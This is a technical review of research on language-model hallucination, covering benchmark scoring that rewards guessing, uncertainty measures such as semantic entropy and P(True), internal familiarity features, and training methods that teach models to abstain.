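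They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some training examples. Repeating as few as 5% of them cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations. The repetition made the models favour statements they had already learned, but didn't change the share of facts that appeared once.

The strength of these effects varied with model type, model size and data, so Miao and Kearns treat the bound as a guide rather than a formula. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) takes the more hopeful view that simple statistics of the training data can give an estimate of the hallucination rate if the model is calibrated well enough. That condition is more plausible for base models than for the chatbots people use.

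### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training can teach a model to decline to answer, so the bound doesn't explain why finished models still guess. OpenAI attributes much of this guessing to how tests are scored. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so by Chow's rule a model should always guess. Developers use these scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so a method that makes a model say "I don't know" more often when it lacks the answer can appear to make the model worse.

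They examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards to see how common this scoring is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the programming test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that doesn't meaningfully help and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, so a model may still score higher by making something up than by admitting it doesn't know. The count dates from mid-2025, and some newer tests, such as *AA-Omniscience*, penalise wrong answers.

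OpenAI argues that adding more hallucination tests won't help much while the main tests still reward guessing. It proposes stating a confidence target in the question. The instructions might ask the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points and "I don't know" loses none. A good model could then use the stated penalty to decide when to guess and when to decline. If the penalty is not stated, a model tuned for one penalty will score below other models when a different one applies.

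*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tests this idea on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers ran each model with and without a safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. When the questions did not mention scoring, the safeguard reduced wrong answers but also lowered every model's accuracy, with GPT-5's falling from 49% to 42%. When the questions stated a penalty of 1 point, the safeguard raised every model's score, with GPT-5's rising from 0.18 to 0.30.

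Stating the penalty did not make the models decline often enough. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

The same paper compares two smaller OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini. With no scoring rule in the question, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini was again slightly more accurate but wrong far more often. When both were instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, and o4-mini got 20.2% right. Guessing gave GPT-5-mini 5.8 points more right answers and 55.9 points more wrong ones. Fewer than one in ten of the answers it had withheld were right, so most of its abstentions were well judged.

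These results don't show how much of today's guessing comes from benchmarks. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the questions even though accuracy scoring gave it no credit for abstaining, which suggests that developers can resist the incentive to guess.

### Inevitability theorems

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the much broader claim that any model used as a general problem solver will hallucinate. They define hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a function that gives the right output for every input, and they prove that no computable model can learn all computable functions. The proof uses a diagonal argument, which lists all the possible models and then constructs a function that disagrees with each of them on at least one input.

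*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version, in which a single set of right answers makes every model fail on infinitely many inputs, whatever its design or training data. It also shows that enough good training data can make the probability of an error negligible. Both results can hold because infinitely many inputs can have a tiny total probability. For example, a model that failed only on questions longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, but no user would notice.

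The amount of data needed depends on how many facts remain unseen, and that number may fall slowly. Kalai and Vempala note that in many natural collections, the share of items that appear exactly once stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

The inevitability theorems also assume that "I don't know" is unacceptable for some inputs, since otherwise a model could avoid every error by always declining to answer. OpenAI uses encryption to illustrate the difference between ignorance and hallucination. No practical model can decrypt a securely encrypted message without the key. A calibrated base model will produce wrong decryptions anyway, but a finished model could decline.

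### What this predicts for narrow models

Kalai and Vempala prove a separate bound for each type of fact. Removing recipes and film reviews from the training text therefore leaves the bound on drug doses where it was. That bound depends on how well the text covers the drugs. Suppose each drug has one maximum dose, and each statement in the text is equally likely to be about any drug in the field:

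| Drugs in the field | Dose statements in training | Expected share of statements about a drug that appears once |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 0.7% |

Halving the number of drugs does not change the share if the amount of text also halves. Five times as much text about the original 2,000 drugs brings the share below 1%. Full coverage is realistic for a closed set of facts, such as the drugs on a hospital's approved list or the sections of a statute. It is much harder for case reports and court rulings, which keep accumulating and contain many details that appear in no other document.

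Choosing only the best sources could even make coverage worse. A collection limited to journal papers leaves out the textbooks, leaflets and news stories that repeat their findings. Including every paper twice would not make up for this, because the same facts would still be missing even though no fact would appear only once. In Miao and Kearns's film experiments, duplicating the whole training set did not change the hallucination rate.

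Error-free training text doesn't remove the bound either, because the proof already assumes that every training example is true. Adding "I don't know" examples to the pretraining text also has a limited effect. In OpenAI's model of arbitrary facts, a calibrated base model learns how often "I don't know" follows each question in the text, whether or not the model has seen the answer, so it would decline some questions it could have answered and still guess on others.

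The best theoretical case for narrow training involves a different possible cause of error, limited capacity. Models have been notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though real references usually appear more than once, in catalogues, authors' web pages and other papers. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, since a model's weights have to encode references along with everything else. For the same reason, they see a case for letting models consult a database, even one built only from the training data. A model of the same size with fewer subjects to store might make fewer errors of this kind.

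General ability can also prevent errors that knowing more facts would not. When OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. If narrow training weakens this kind of ability, it could cause more errors than the extra room for facts prevents.

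These predictions all concern base models. Post-training can teach a general or a specialised model to decline to answer, so the theory sets no minimum hallucination rate for a finished product. It does suggest a risk in domain adaptation, because further training a finished chatbot to predict medical text, for example, returns to the objective that encouraged guessing and may undo some of the post-training.

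The argument from scoring also applies to narrow models. If developers choose between versions of a medical model by their accuracy on exam questions, guessing improves a version's chance of being chosen, as it does for a general model. However, a sensible penalty for wrong answers may be easier to set for a specialised service. OpenAI considers it impractical for a general benchmark to match penalties to real harms, because those harms depend on the problem, the application and the users. A hospital pharmacy knows its users and what a wrong dose could do, so it could put a suitable confidence target in the instructions to any model, general or specialised.

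A system can avoid hallucination entirely if it answers only a narrow set of questions. OpenAI's example combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or add 3 and 8, and it replies "I don't know" to anything that isn't in the database or a well-formed calculation. If the entries are correct, it never hallucinates, but its coverage of the questions people might ask is tiny. The system is reliable because it restricts what it answers, whereas narrow training restricts only the text a model learns from.

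Theory can't establish how large these effects are in real models. Counting the facts that appear only once in a huge body of text would require recognising every paraphrase of each fact, and Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their form of calibration may be intractable to measure. Without those figures, nobody can calculate whether a medical collection omits fewer relevant facts than the web does, or whether the difference would survive post-training. The mathematics also provides no way to weigh the capacity a narrow model might free for its own field against the general knowledge and reasoning it might lose.

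## Experiments on measuring a model's uncertainty

Researchers can get a confidence score from a language model without changing its weights. They can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to the words in its answer, prompt the model to state a score, compare several of its answers to the same question, or measure activity inside the network.

Many studies compare scores by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. In the earlier table of ten answers, the seven right and three wrong answers form 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Score X ranks the right answer higher in 19 of these pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. Score Y does so in 10, which gives 0.48.

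### Word probabilities

A model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each one. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. This score takes almost no extra computation, because the model produces the probabilities anyway, but some commercial services do not reveal them.

Multiplying the token probabilities penalizes long answers. If every token has a probability of 90%, a five-token answer has a probability of 59% and a twenty-token answer has a probability of 12%. Averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities removes this effect. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this average in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* but acknowledge that it has little theoretical justification.

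A more serious problem remains after averaging, because each probability applies to one particular wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" split the probability of a single answer, so a model can be certain of the answer and still give a low probability to every sentence that states it. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that token probabilities therefore mix variation in wording with uncertainty about meaning.

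Zhang and colleagues tested the average token probability on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, they withheld the 27% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers with the lowest average probability. Of these, 44% were wrong. The model's overall error rate was about 40%, so withholding answers at random would have worked nearly as well.

### Asking the model about its answer

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced a score called P(True). The model first answers a question. A new prompt then shows it the question and its answer, and asks whether the answer is true. The score is the probability of the reply "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If "True" has a probability of 60% and "False" has a probability of 20%, P(True) is 0.75.

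This method needs one short extra run of the model and access to its probabilities. The 2022 paper found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. They were better at judging an answer after seeing several of their own attempts at the question. The researchers also trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they know the answer, called P(IK) for "I know". These predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated there.

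A simpler method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This adds a few words to the reply and works through any chat window. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried it on ten models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, using Humanity's Last Exam among other tests. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89%, with a gap of 50 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. If it was overconfident throughout, it was right about 39% of the time. Dropping its least confident answers still raised its accuracy, so the percentages were useful for ranking its answers by how likely they were to be right.

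GPT-4.1-mini stated an average confidence of 91%, with a gap of 84 points, and its percentages barely helped identify the right answers. But that exam is unusually hard. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on more ordinary questions, which found that the stated confidence of models trained on human feedback was often better calibrated than their token probabilities.

### Grouping answers by meaning

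A model usually chooses each token partly at random, so asking the same question again can produce a different answer. If the model is guessing, the answers tend to disagree. The simplest score based on this is the share of answers that match the most common one, but comparing answers word by word would count paraphrases as disagreement.

Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, groups the answers by meaning before measuring how much they disagree. It has five steps:

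1. Ask the question ten times at a temperature of 1, a setting that keeps the choice of tokens close to the model's own probabilities. Ask once more at a temperature of 0.1, which favours the most probable tokens, to get the answer for the user.
2. Take the ten sampled answers one at a time and compare each with the first member of every existing group. If the two answers imply each other in the context of the question, put the new answer in that group. If it matches no group, start a new one.
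3. Estimate the probability *p* of each group. If token probabilities are available, add up the probabilities of the answers in the group and divide by the total for all groups. Otherwise, use the group's share of the ten answers, which is the "discrete" version of the method.
4. Calculate the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where the sum covers all groups.
5. Decline to answer if the entropy is above a chosen threshold.

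Each answer has to imply the other because one can be more specific. For example, "1 October 1998" implies "1998", but not the reverse.

Farquhar and colleagues mention a model that, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes gave the right answer, the mutant protein KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Suppose ten sampled answers to this question fall into three groups:

| Meaning | Answers | *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
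|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| KRAS G12D | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| EGFR | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The semantic entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten had different meanings. Without the grouping step, ten different sentences naming KRAS G12C would also score 2.30.

Lower entropy does not always mean that more samples support the leading answer. If five answers named one protein and five named another, the entropy would be 0.69, which is lower than the 0.80 when seven of the ten samples agreed. With a threshold of 0.75, the system would answer in the even split but abstain when seven samples agreed.

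Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models, including Llama 2 Chat and Mistral, with five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, school mathematics and queries from Google searches. The models answered closed-book in full sentences. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set. Zhang and colleagues instead compared scores by fixing how many answers to withhold and counting how many of those were wrong. Their figures imply that if answers had been withheld at random, about 55% of the withheld answers would have been wrong.

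| Confidence score | Extra work for each question | AUROC in Farquhar and colleagues | Withheld answers that were wrong in Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | None | – | 59% |
| Entropy of exact wordings | Ten more answers | 0.691 | – |
| Classifier reading internal activity | Almost none, after training on marked answers | 0.687 | – |
| P(True) | One short run, plus ten more answers in the version of Farquhar and colleagues | 0.698 | 75% |
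| Semantic entropy | Ten more answers, then grouping | 0.790 | 85% |

P(True) improved with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller in today's much larger models. Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes.

The improvement takes a lot of computation. Besides the ten extra answers, the method needs a second model to judge whether answers imply each other. In the sotorasib example, if the seven matching answers came first, the grouping would take 11 comparisons, or up to 22 checks of whether one answer implies another. Longer texts take even more computation. To check biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues broke them into 150 factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. The method beat P(True) overall, though P(True) was slightly better once the system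 rejected the 20% of claims with the worst scores.

*Abstention is all you need* (2025) uses a separate system to decide whether to reject an answer. This system takes less compute and doesn't require running the language model or having access to its internals. It does need training data, whereas semantic entropy needs labeled examples only to set the threshold.

### Mistakes the model repeats

Now suppose all ten answers name KRAS G12D. There is one group with *p* = 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, the same as if all ten answers had been right. Taking a hundred samples or using a majority count would not help if the model gave the same false answer every time.

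Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only "confabulations", which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. A model that has learned a common misconception makes the same error consistently, so checking whether its answers agree won't reveal the error. Training on specialist text might replace some scattered guesses with consistent errors of this kind, for example if an outdated treatment guideline is repeated throughout a medical collection.

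The grouping step can also overstate a model's uncertainty. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 Chat 70B sometimes gave 1 October 1998 and sometimes only 1998. The method put these answers in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain, although the answers were compatible.

Questions without an answer are harder still. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether semantic entropy could separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Across ten models, its AUROC ranged from 0.42 to 0.60 and averaged 0.53, close to chance. This does not contradict the earlier result, because the task is different. Semantic entropy would be zero whether a model replied "nobody knows" ten times or invented the same answer ten times.

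When a question leaves out necessary information, a model's written reasoning can also signal uncertainty. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning about complete mathematics problems with reasoning about the same problems with a detail removed. They collected 102 phrases typical of reasoning about the incomplete problems, such as "impossible to determine". Their program checks how often these phrases appear every 250 tokens and stops the model if the frequency gets too high. The system can then decline to answer or ask for the missing detail.

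To set the limit, they record the highest frequency on each of a set of complete problems. With 99 such problems and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, the limit is the 95th lowest of these peaks. This requires no examples of incomplete questions, which is useful because developers can't foresee every way a user might leave something out. In tests on 12 reasoning models, the gains were largest in mathematics. The method works only if the service shows the model's reasoning, but it doesn't need access to probabilities or internal activity.

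### Familiar and unfamiliar names

The scores described so far mostly depend on what a model writes or the probabilities it assigns. Researchers have also looked for signs of missing knowledge earlier, in the network's internal activity. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break this activity down into many features, only a few of them active at once. They asked Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

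For all four types of name, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, "Michael Jordan" and the song "Yellow Submarine" activated a known-name feature, while the altered versions "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine" activated an unknown-name feature.

To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers strengthened them while the 2-billion-parameter chat model read 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every question, and could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature slightly reduced how often it declined. Editing the weights so that no part of the network could produce the unknown-name signal made the model decline far less often. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter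 Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The unknown-name feature also interferes with recall. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in a text, and some of them retrieve facts associated with a name. Strengthening the feature made these heads attend less to names, even known ones.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, before post-training, and the same features controlled whether the chat model declined to answer. This suggests that pretraining creates a familiarity signal and that post-training connects it to saying "I don't know". They also found a feature in an earlier small Gemma chat model that separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature was active on statements like "the cause of the fire is still under investigation".

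Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. One group of features is active by default and leads the model to say it lacks information. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the default group and let the model answer. Claude therefore answered a question about Michael Jordan but declined one about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers activated the known-answer features, or suppressed the "can't answer" features, the model consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

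The same error can occur without any intervention. If the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, the name may still switch off the default, and the model then makes up an answer.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the full study, also describes the limits of this evidence. The researchers traced connections in a simplified replacement for the model and tested the results by intervening in the real one. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases to publish. The study establishes that the mechanism exists, but not what share of hallucinations it causes.

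If familiarity with a name does make a model less likely to decline a question, specialised training could lead to more guessing. Training on medical text would make thousands of drug names familiar to a model, including drugs whose maximum dose the text never gives. The model might then guess doses that it would previously have declined to state. This remains a hypothesis, because these studies examined only general models.

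### A late correction

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of a network that determine whether a model answers or abstains on unanswerable questions. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions, including questions about passages that lack the requested fact. Just before each model wrote its first token, they compared its highest score for a token that would begin an answer with its highest score for one that would begin a reply such as "I don't know". The difference between the two scores correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

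They then attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and to each layer that processes information between attention steps. A gate of 1 leaves a component's output unchanged, and a gate of 0 removes it. They first adjusted the gates to favour answering on answerable questions and abstaining on the others. They then added pressure to close every gate and, in a separate run, to open every gate. Components that stayed open under pressure to close promote answering, and components that stayed closed under pressure to open promote abstention. A median of 5.2% of components belonged to one of these two groups, which together make up the "commit-abstain circuit".

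Amplifying the groups by up to three times had opposite effects:

| Amplified components | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Those promoting answering | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Those promoting abstention | 41.5% | 19.7% |

The components that promote answering had a stronger effect than those that promote abstention. Amplifying the answering components to ten times their normal output almost eliminated wrongly declined questions, but amplifying the abstention components even to a thousand times their normal output did not stop the model from answering unanswerable questions. The abstention components also tend to act in later layers, after the preference for answering has built up. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models often contain a signal that a question is unanswerable, but that this signal comes too late or is too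 weak to change the decision.

Removing the components that promote answering made the models answer more of the questions they had previously declined, and left them much worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. These components therefore do more than promote answering.

A small classifier that reads the circuit made more accurate decisions than the model (81.4%, or 12.2 percentage points higher) and wrongly declined fewer answerable questions (12.7%, compared with 32.0%). It requires labeled examples and access to the network, but leaves the language model unchanged.

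Anthropic found that the model declined by default and familiarity overrode this, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found that a preference for answering came first and abstention acted as a correction. Both accounts may be right, because the models and questions differ. The model never learned the answer to a question about an unknown person, while a passage with a missing fact contains many familiar words.

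### Turning confidence into a decision

A model that can state its confidence may not use it to decide whether to answer. Wang and colleagues told models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, varying the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points, and let them answer or abstain. Under Chow's rule, a model facing a 100-point penalty should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. As the penalty rose, the models' abstention rates and stated confidence hardly changed. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

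The researchers then decided outside the model whether to answer or abstain, by comparing the model's stated confidence with the threshold for each penalty. This raised all ten models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam. With penalties of 10 points or more, GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from −0.52 to −0.17. But all ten models still scored below zero, the score for declining every question, because overconfident wrong answers still passed the threshold. Using graded calibration questions to set the threshold would avoid taking the stated percentages at face value. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the test does not show how the strongest current models behave.

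Zhang and colleagues also keep the decision to abstain outside the model. Their method, TAPS, first uses reinforcement learning to make the model more accurate. The reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, so the model doesn't learn when to abstain. Selective prediction then uses a separate confidence score to select which answers to release, so the developer can change the coverage without retraining the model.

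They compared this with R-Tuning, UCPO and TruthRL, three methods that train a model to abstain. Each comparison held coverage at the level that the trained model had settled on. The figures are selective risk, averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions:

| Method that set the coverage | Model trained to abstain | Original model with semantic entropy | TAPS with a classifier |
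|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |

Semantic entropy beat R-Tuning and UCPO without additional training. TruthRL did better than semantic entropy because it answered more questions correctly, and accuracy training gave TAPS much the same benefit. TruthRL was no better at choosing which questions to decline. About 84% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong, compared with 85% for semantic entropy.

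The classifier in TAPS uses the network's activity at an answer's last token to predict whether the answer is correct. It performed better here than Farquhar and colleagues' similar classifier, perhaps because it was trained on thousands of marked answers and theirs on 400. Accuracy training sometimes made the other confidence scores worse, especially in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the classifier largely kept its performance when refitted to the trained model.

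### From one domain to another

A classifier that works on general questions may fail on specialist ones. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested this with "hallucination neurons", the fewer than 0.1% of a network's neurons whose activity predicts wrong answers. They used five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. For each domain, they trained a classifier that selected the most informative neurons and tested it on all six.

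Classifiers tested on the domain they were trained on had an average AUROC of 0.783. On a different domain the average fell to 0.563, not much better than chance. A classifier trained on general knowledge scored 0.861 on general knowledge, 0.582 on law and 0.617 on finance. Some classifiers did worse than chance on a new domain. In one model, a classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgement, so it usually rated wrong answers as more likely to be correct than right ones.

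The tasks also differed between domains, which makes the result harder to interpret. The finance test asked models to classify the sentiment of sentences, and the code test asked them to find security flaws. Vaddi and Vaddi counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, so many of these errors were misjudgements rather than invented facts. Transfer was best between law and science, at about 0.7 in both directions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that this is because both fields use similar logical reasoning, but both tests were also multiple choice, which may explain the transfer. A fairer test of subject matter would use the same kind of factual question in every field.

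The neurons are also poor targets for preventing hallucination, because they indicate errors but have little effect on whether errors occur. Switching them off changed the rate of wrong answers by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

Other signals carry over better, at least between similar tasks. The known-name and unknown-name features worked for both songs and cities. Nguyen and colleagues' classifier was still an average of 6.9 percentage points more accurate than the models' own decisions on two new sets of questions. The internal-activity classifier that Farquhar and colleagues tested got worse when its training questions came from a different source. Semantic entropy was more robust when the questions changed, possibly because it doesn't require training a classifier.

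Vaddi and Vaddi recommend a separate detector for each domain. An assistant that handles both law and finance would need two sets of labeled answers, two classifiers and a way to choose between them for each question. A service confined to one field would need only one set and one classifier. Its developers could fit the detector to a general model, as they could with a threshold, but they would need access to the model's internal activity, which ordinary commercial interfaces don't provide.

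## Experiments on training models to abstain

Developers can train a model to decline questions itself, instead of leaving the model unchanged and using a confidence score to decide when to decline. A service then needs no extra samples, classifier or threshold. But this training also changes the model's answers, which makes the results harder to interpret. A trained model can make fewer errors because it declines questions it would have answered wrongly, because it answers more questions correctly, or simply because it declines more often.

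### Relabelling the questions a model fails

In ordinary fine-tuning, every question comes with its right answer, whether or not the model learned that answer in pretraining. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, argue that this teaches a model to guess, because it practises producing answers that it has no basis for. Their method has three steps:

1. Put every training question to the model and compare its answer with the reference answer.
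2. Sort the questions into those it got right ("certain") and those it got wrong ("uncertain").
3. Fine-tune the model on both groups, with a label that marks the difference.

The main version adds the label "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after the reference answer. A variant, which later studies often use, replaces the answers to uncertain questions with an expression of uncertainty.

The researchers tested models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and measured how well their confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, the largest model scored 68.9% on this measure for subjects it had trained on, compared with 51.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Smaller models gained less, and one did worse on unfamiliar topics in another dataset than it did after ordinary fine-tuning.

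*Alignment for Honesty* (2023) introduced a way to measure over-abstention by comparing a model before and after training. The over-conservativeness score is the share of questions the model answered correctly before training that it declines afterward. The prudence score measures how often it declines questions it cannot answer. The honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness.

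Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. After training, it declines 12 of those 60 and 30 of the other 40, and still gets the last 10 wrong. Its over-conservativeness is 20%, its prudence is 75% and its honesty score is 77.5%. A model that declined every question would score 50%, as would one that never declined and made the same 40 errors as before.

### Labels that go out of date

An "I don't know" label is specific to one model at one time. Suppose a model fails a question about the maximum dose of a drug, and the developers label the question "I don't know". If they then train the model on pharmacology texts that state the dose, the old label teaches it to decline a question it can now answer. Reusing the labels for a smaller model causes the opposite error. The smaller model will be unable to answer some questions that the first model answered correctly, and training it on those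 answers encourages guessing. Developers who adapt a general model to medicine would therefore need to retest it afterward and write new labels.

The test can also mislabel questions from the start, since a model that answers correctly half the time may fail on the one attempt. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by sampling 256 answers to each question and labelling a question "I don't know" only if all 256 were wrong. That takes far more computation, and the labels still go out of date as soon as training begins to change the model.

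### Rewarding three outcomes

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels because it scores the replies that the model currently gives. The usual reward for factual or mathematical questions has two values, one for a right answer and a lower one for anything else, so abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer. A three-outcome reward gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. The table shows the expected reward for answering:

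| Chance of being right | Wrong answer loses 1 point | Wrong answer loses 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 | 0.3 − 0.7 × 5 = −3.2 |
| 70% | 0.7 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.7 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8 |

Abstaining scores 0, so a model with a 30% chance of being correct should abstain under both penalties. With a 70% chance, it should answer under the smaller penalty but abstain under the larger one, where it should answer only if its chance is at least 83%.

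In Wei and colleagues' method, the model writes several replies to the same question, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose a group has two replies, one wrong and the other "I don't know". Under a two-outcome reward both score −1, so training makes neither more likely. Under a three-outcome reward that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, the average is −0.5, so training makes the abstention more likely. If a group instead has two right answers and one abstention, the average is 0.67, and training makes the abstention less likely. The incentive to abstain on a question therefore weakens as the model learns to answer it.

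Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives Llama's closed-book results, averaged over the four sets. Coverage and selective risk are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers.

| Training | Coverage | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
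| None (instructions only) | 85% | 53% | 62% |
| Fine-tuning on right answers | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels | 53% | 34% | 63% |
| Reinforcement learning, two outcomes | 100% | 63% | 63% |
| Reinforcement learning, three outcomes | 52% | 21% | 40% |

Fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels did not lower selective risk, so the remaining answers were no more reliable than before. Hallucination appears to fall by more than a third if errors are divided by all questions, including unanswered ones. The three-outcome reward led to almost the same coverage with a much lower risk. The labels worked better for Qwen, reducing its risk from 73% to 54%, but the three-outcome reward reduced it to 41% and left more questions answered.

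Wei and colleagues also combined the two approaches by giving the model an extra reward for declining questions labeled "I don't know". When the models could read retrieved documents, the extra reward lowered the average score (right answers minus wrong ones) from 25.6 to 23.2. The researchers attribute the decline to the labels, which stayed fixed while the model's knowledge changed.

### Choosing the penalty

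*TruthRL* always deducts 1 point for a wrong answer. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied the penalty in a method they call reinforced hesitation. They first trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie. With no penalty, the model answered nearly every puzzle and got about 15% wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5 points, it got fewer than 2% wrong, and declined to answer 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones.

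They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on difficult competition mathematics. The last two columns apply two different penalties to the results:

| Penalty in training | Coverage | Selective risk | Average score if an error costs 1 | Average score if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 100% | 11.4% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 94% | 6.7% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 66% | 4.2% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 reduced wrong answers by 3.5 percentage points and right answers by about 25, or roughly seven right answers lost for every error avoided. Most of the additional abstentions were therefore over-abstention as defined here. They still raised the score under the 10-point penalty, because with a penalty that high, abstaining scores better on average than giving an answer that is nearly 90% likely to be right.

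Models sometimes abstain when the penalty for a wrong answer does not justify it. Mohamadi and colleagues gave the penalty-1 model the same logic puzzle again each time it declined to answer, up to 64 attempts. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. About four in five of the recovered answers were correct, although a penalty of 1 justifies declining only when the chance of answering correctly is below one half.

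Training can also produce a model that declines everything, as happened to the puzzle model with a penalty of 20. With a penalty of 10, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles after 80 training steps, but recovered to about 10% by step 300. *KARL* (2026) explains why some models never recover. Early in training, many groups of replies contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and each such group pushes the model towards abstaining. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal, so no reply is above average and learning stops. *TIAR* (2026) tries to prevent excessive abstention by adjusting the training signal to the difficulty of each question.

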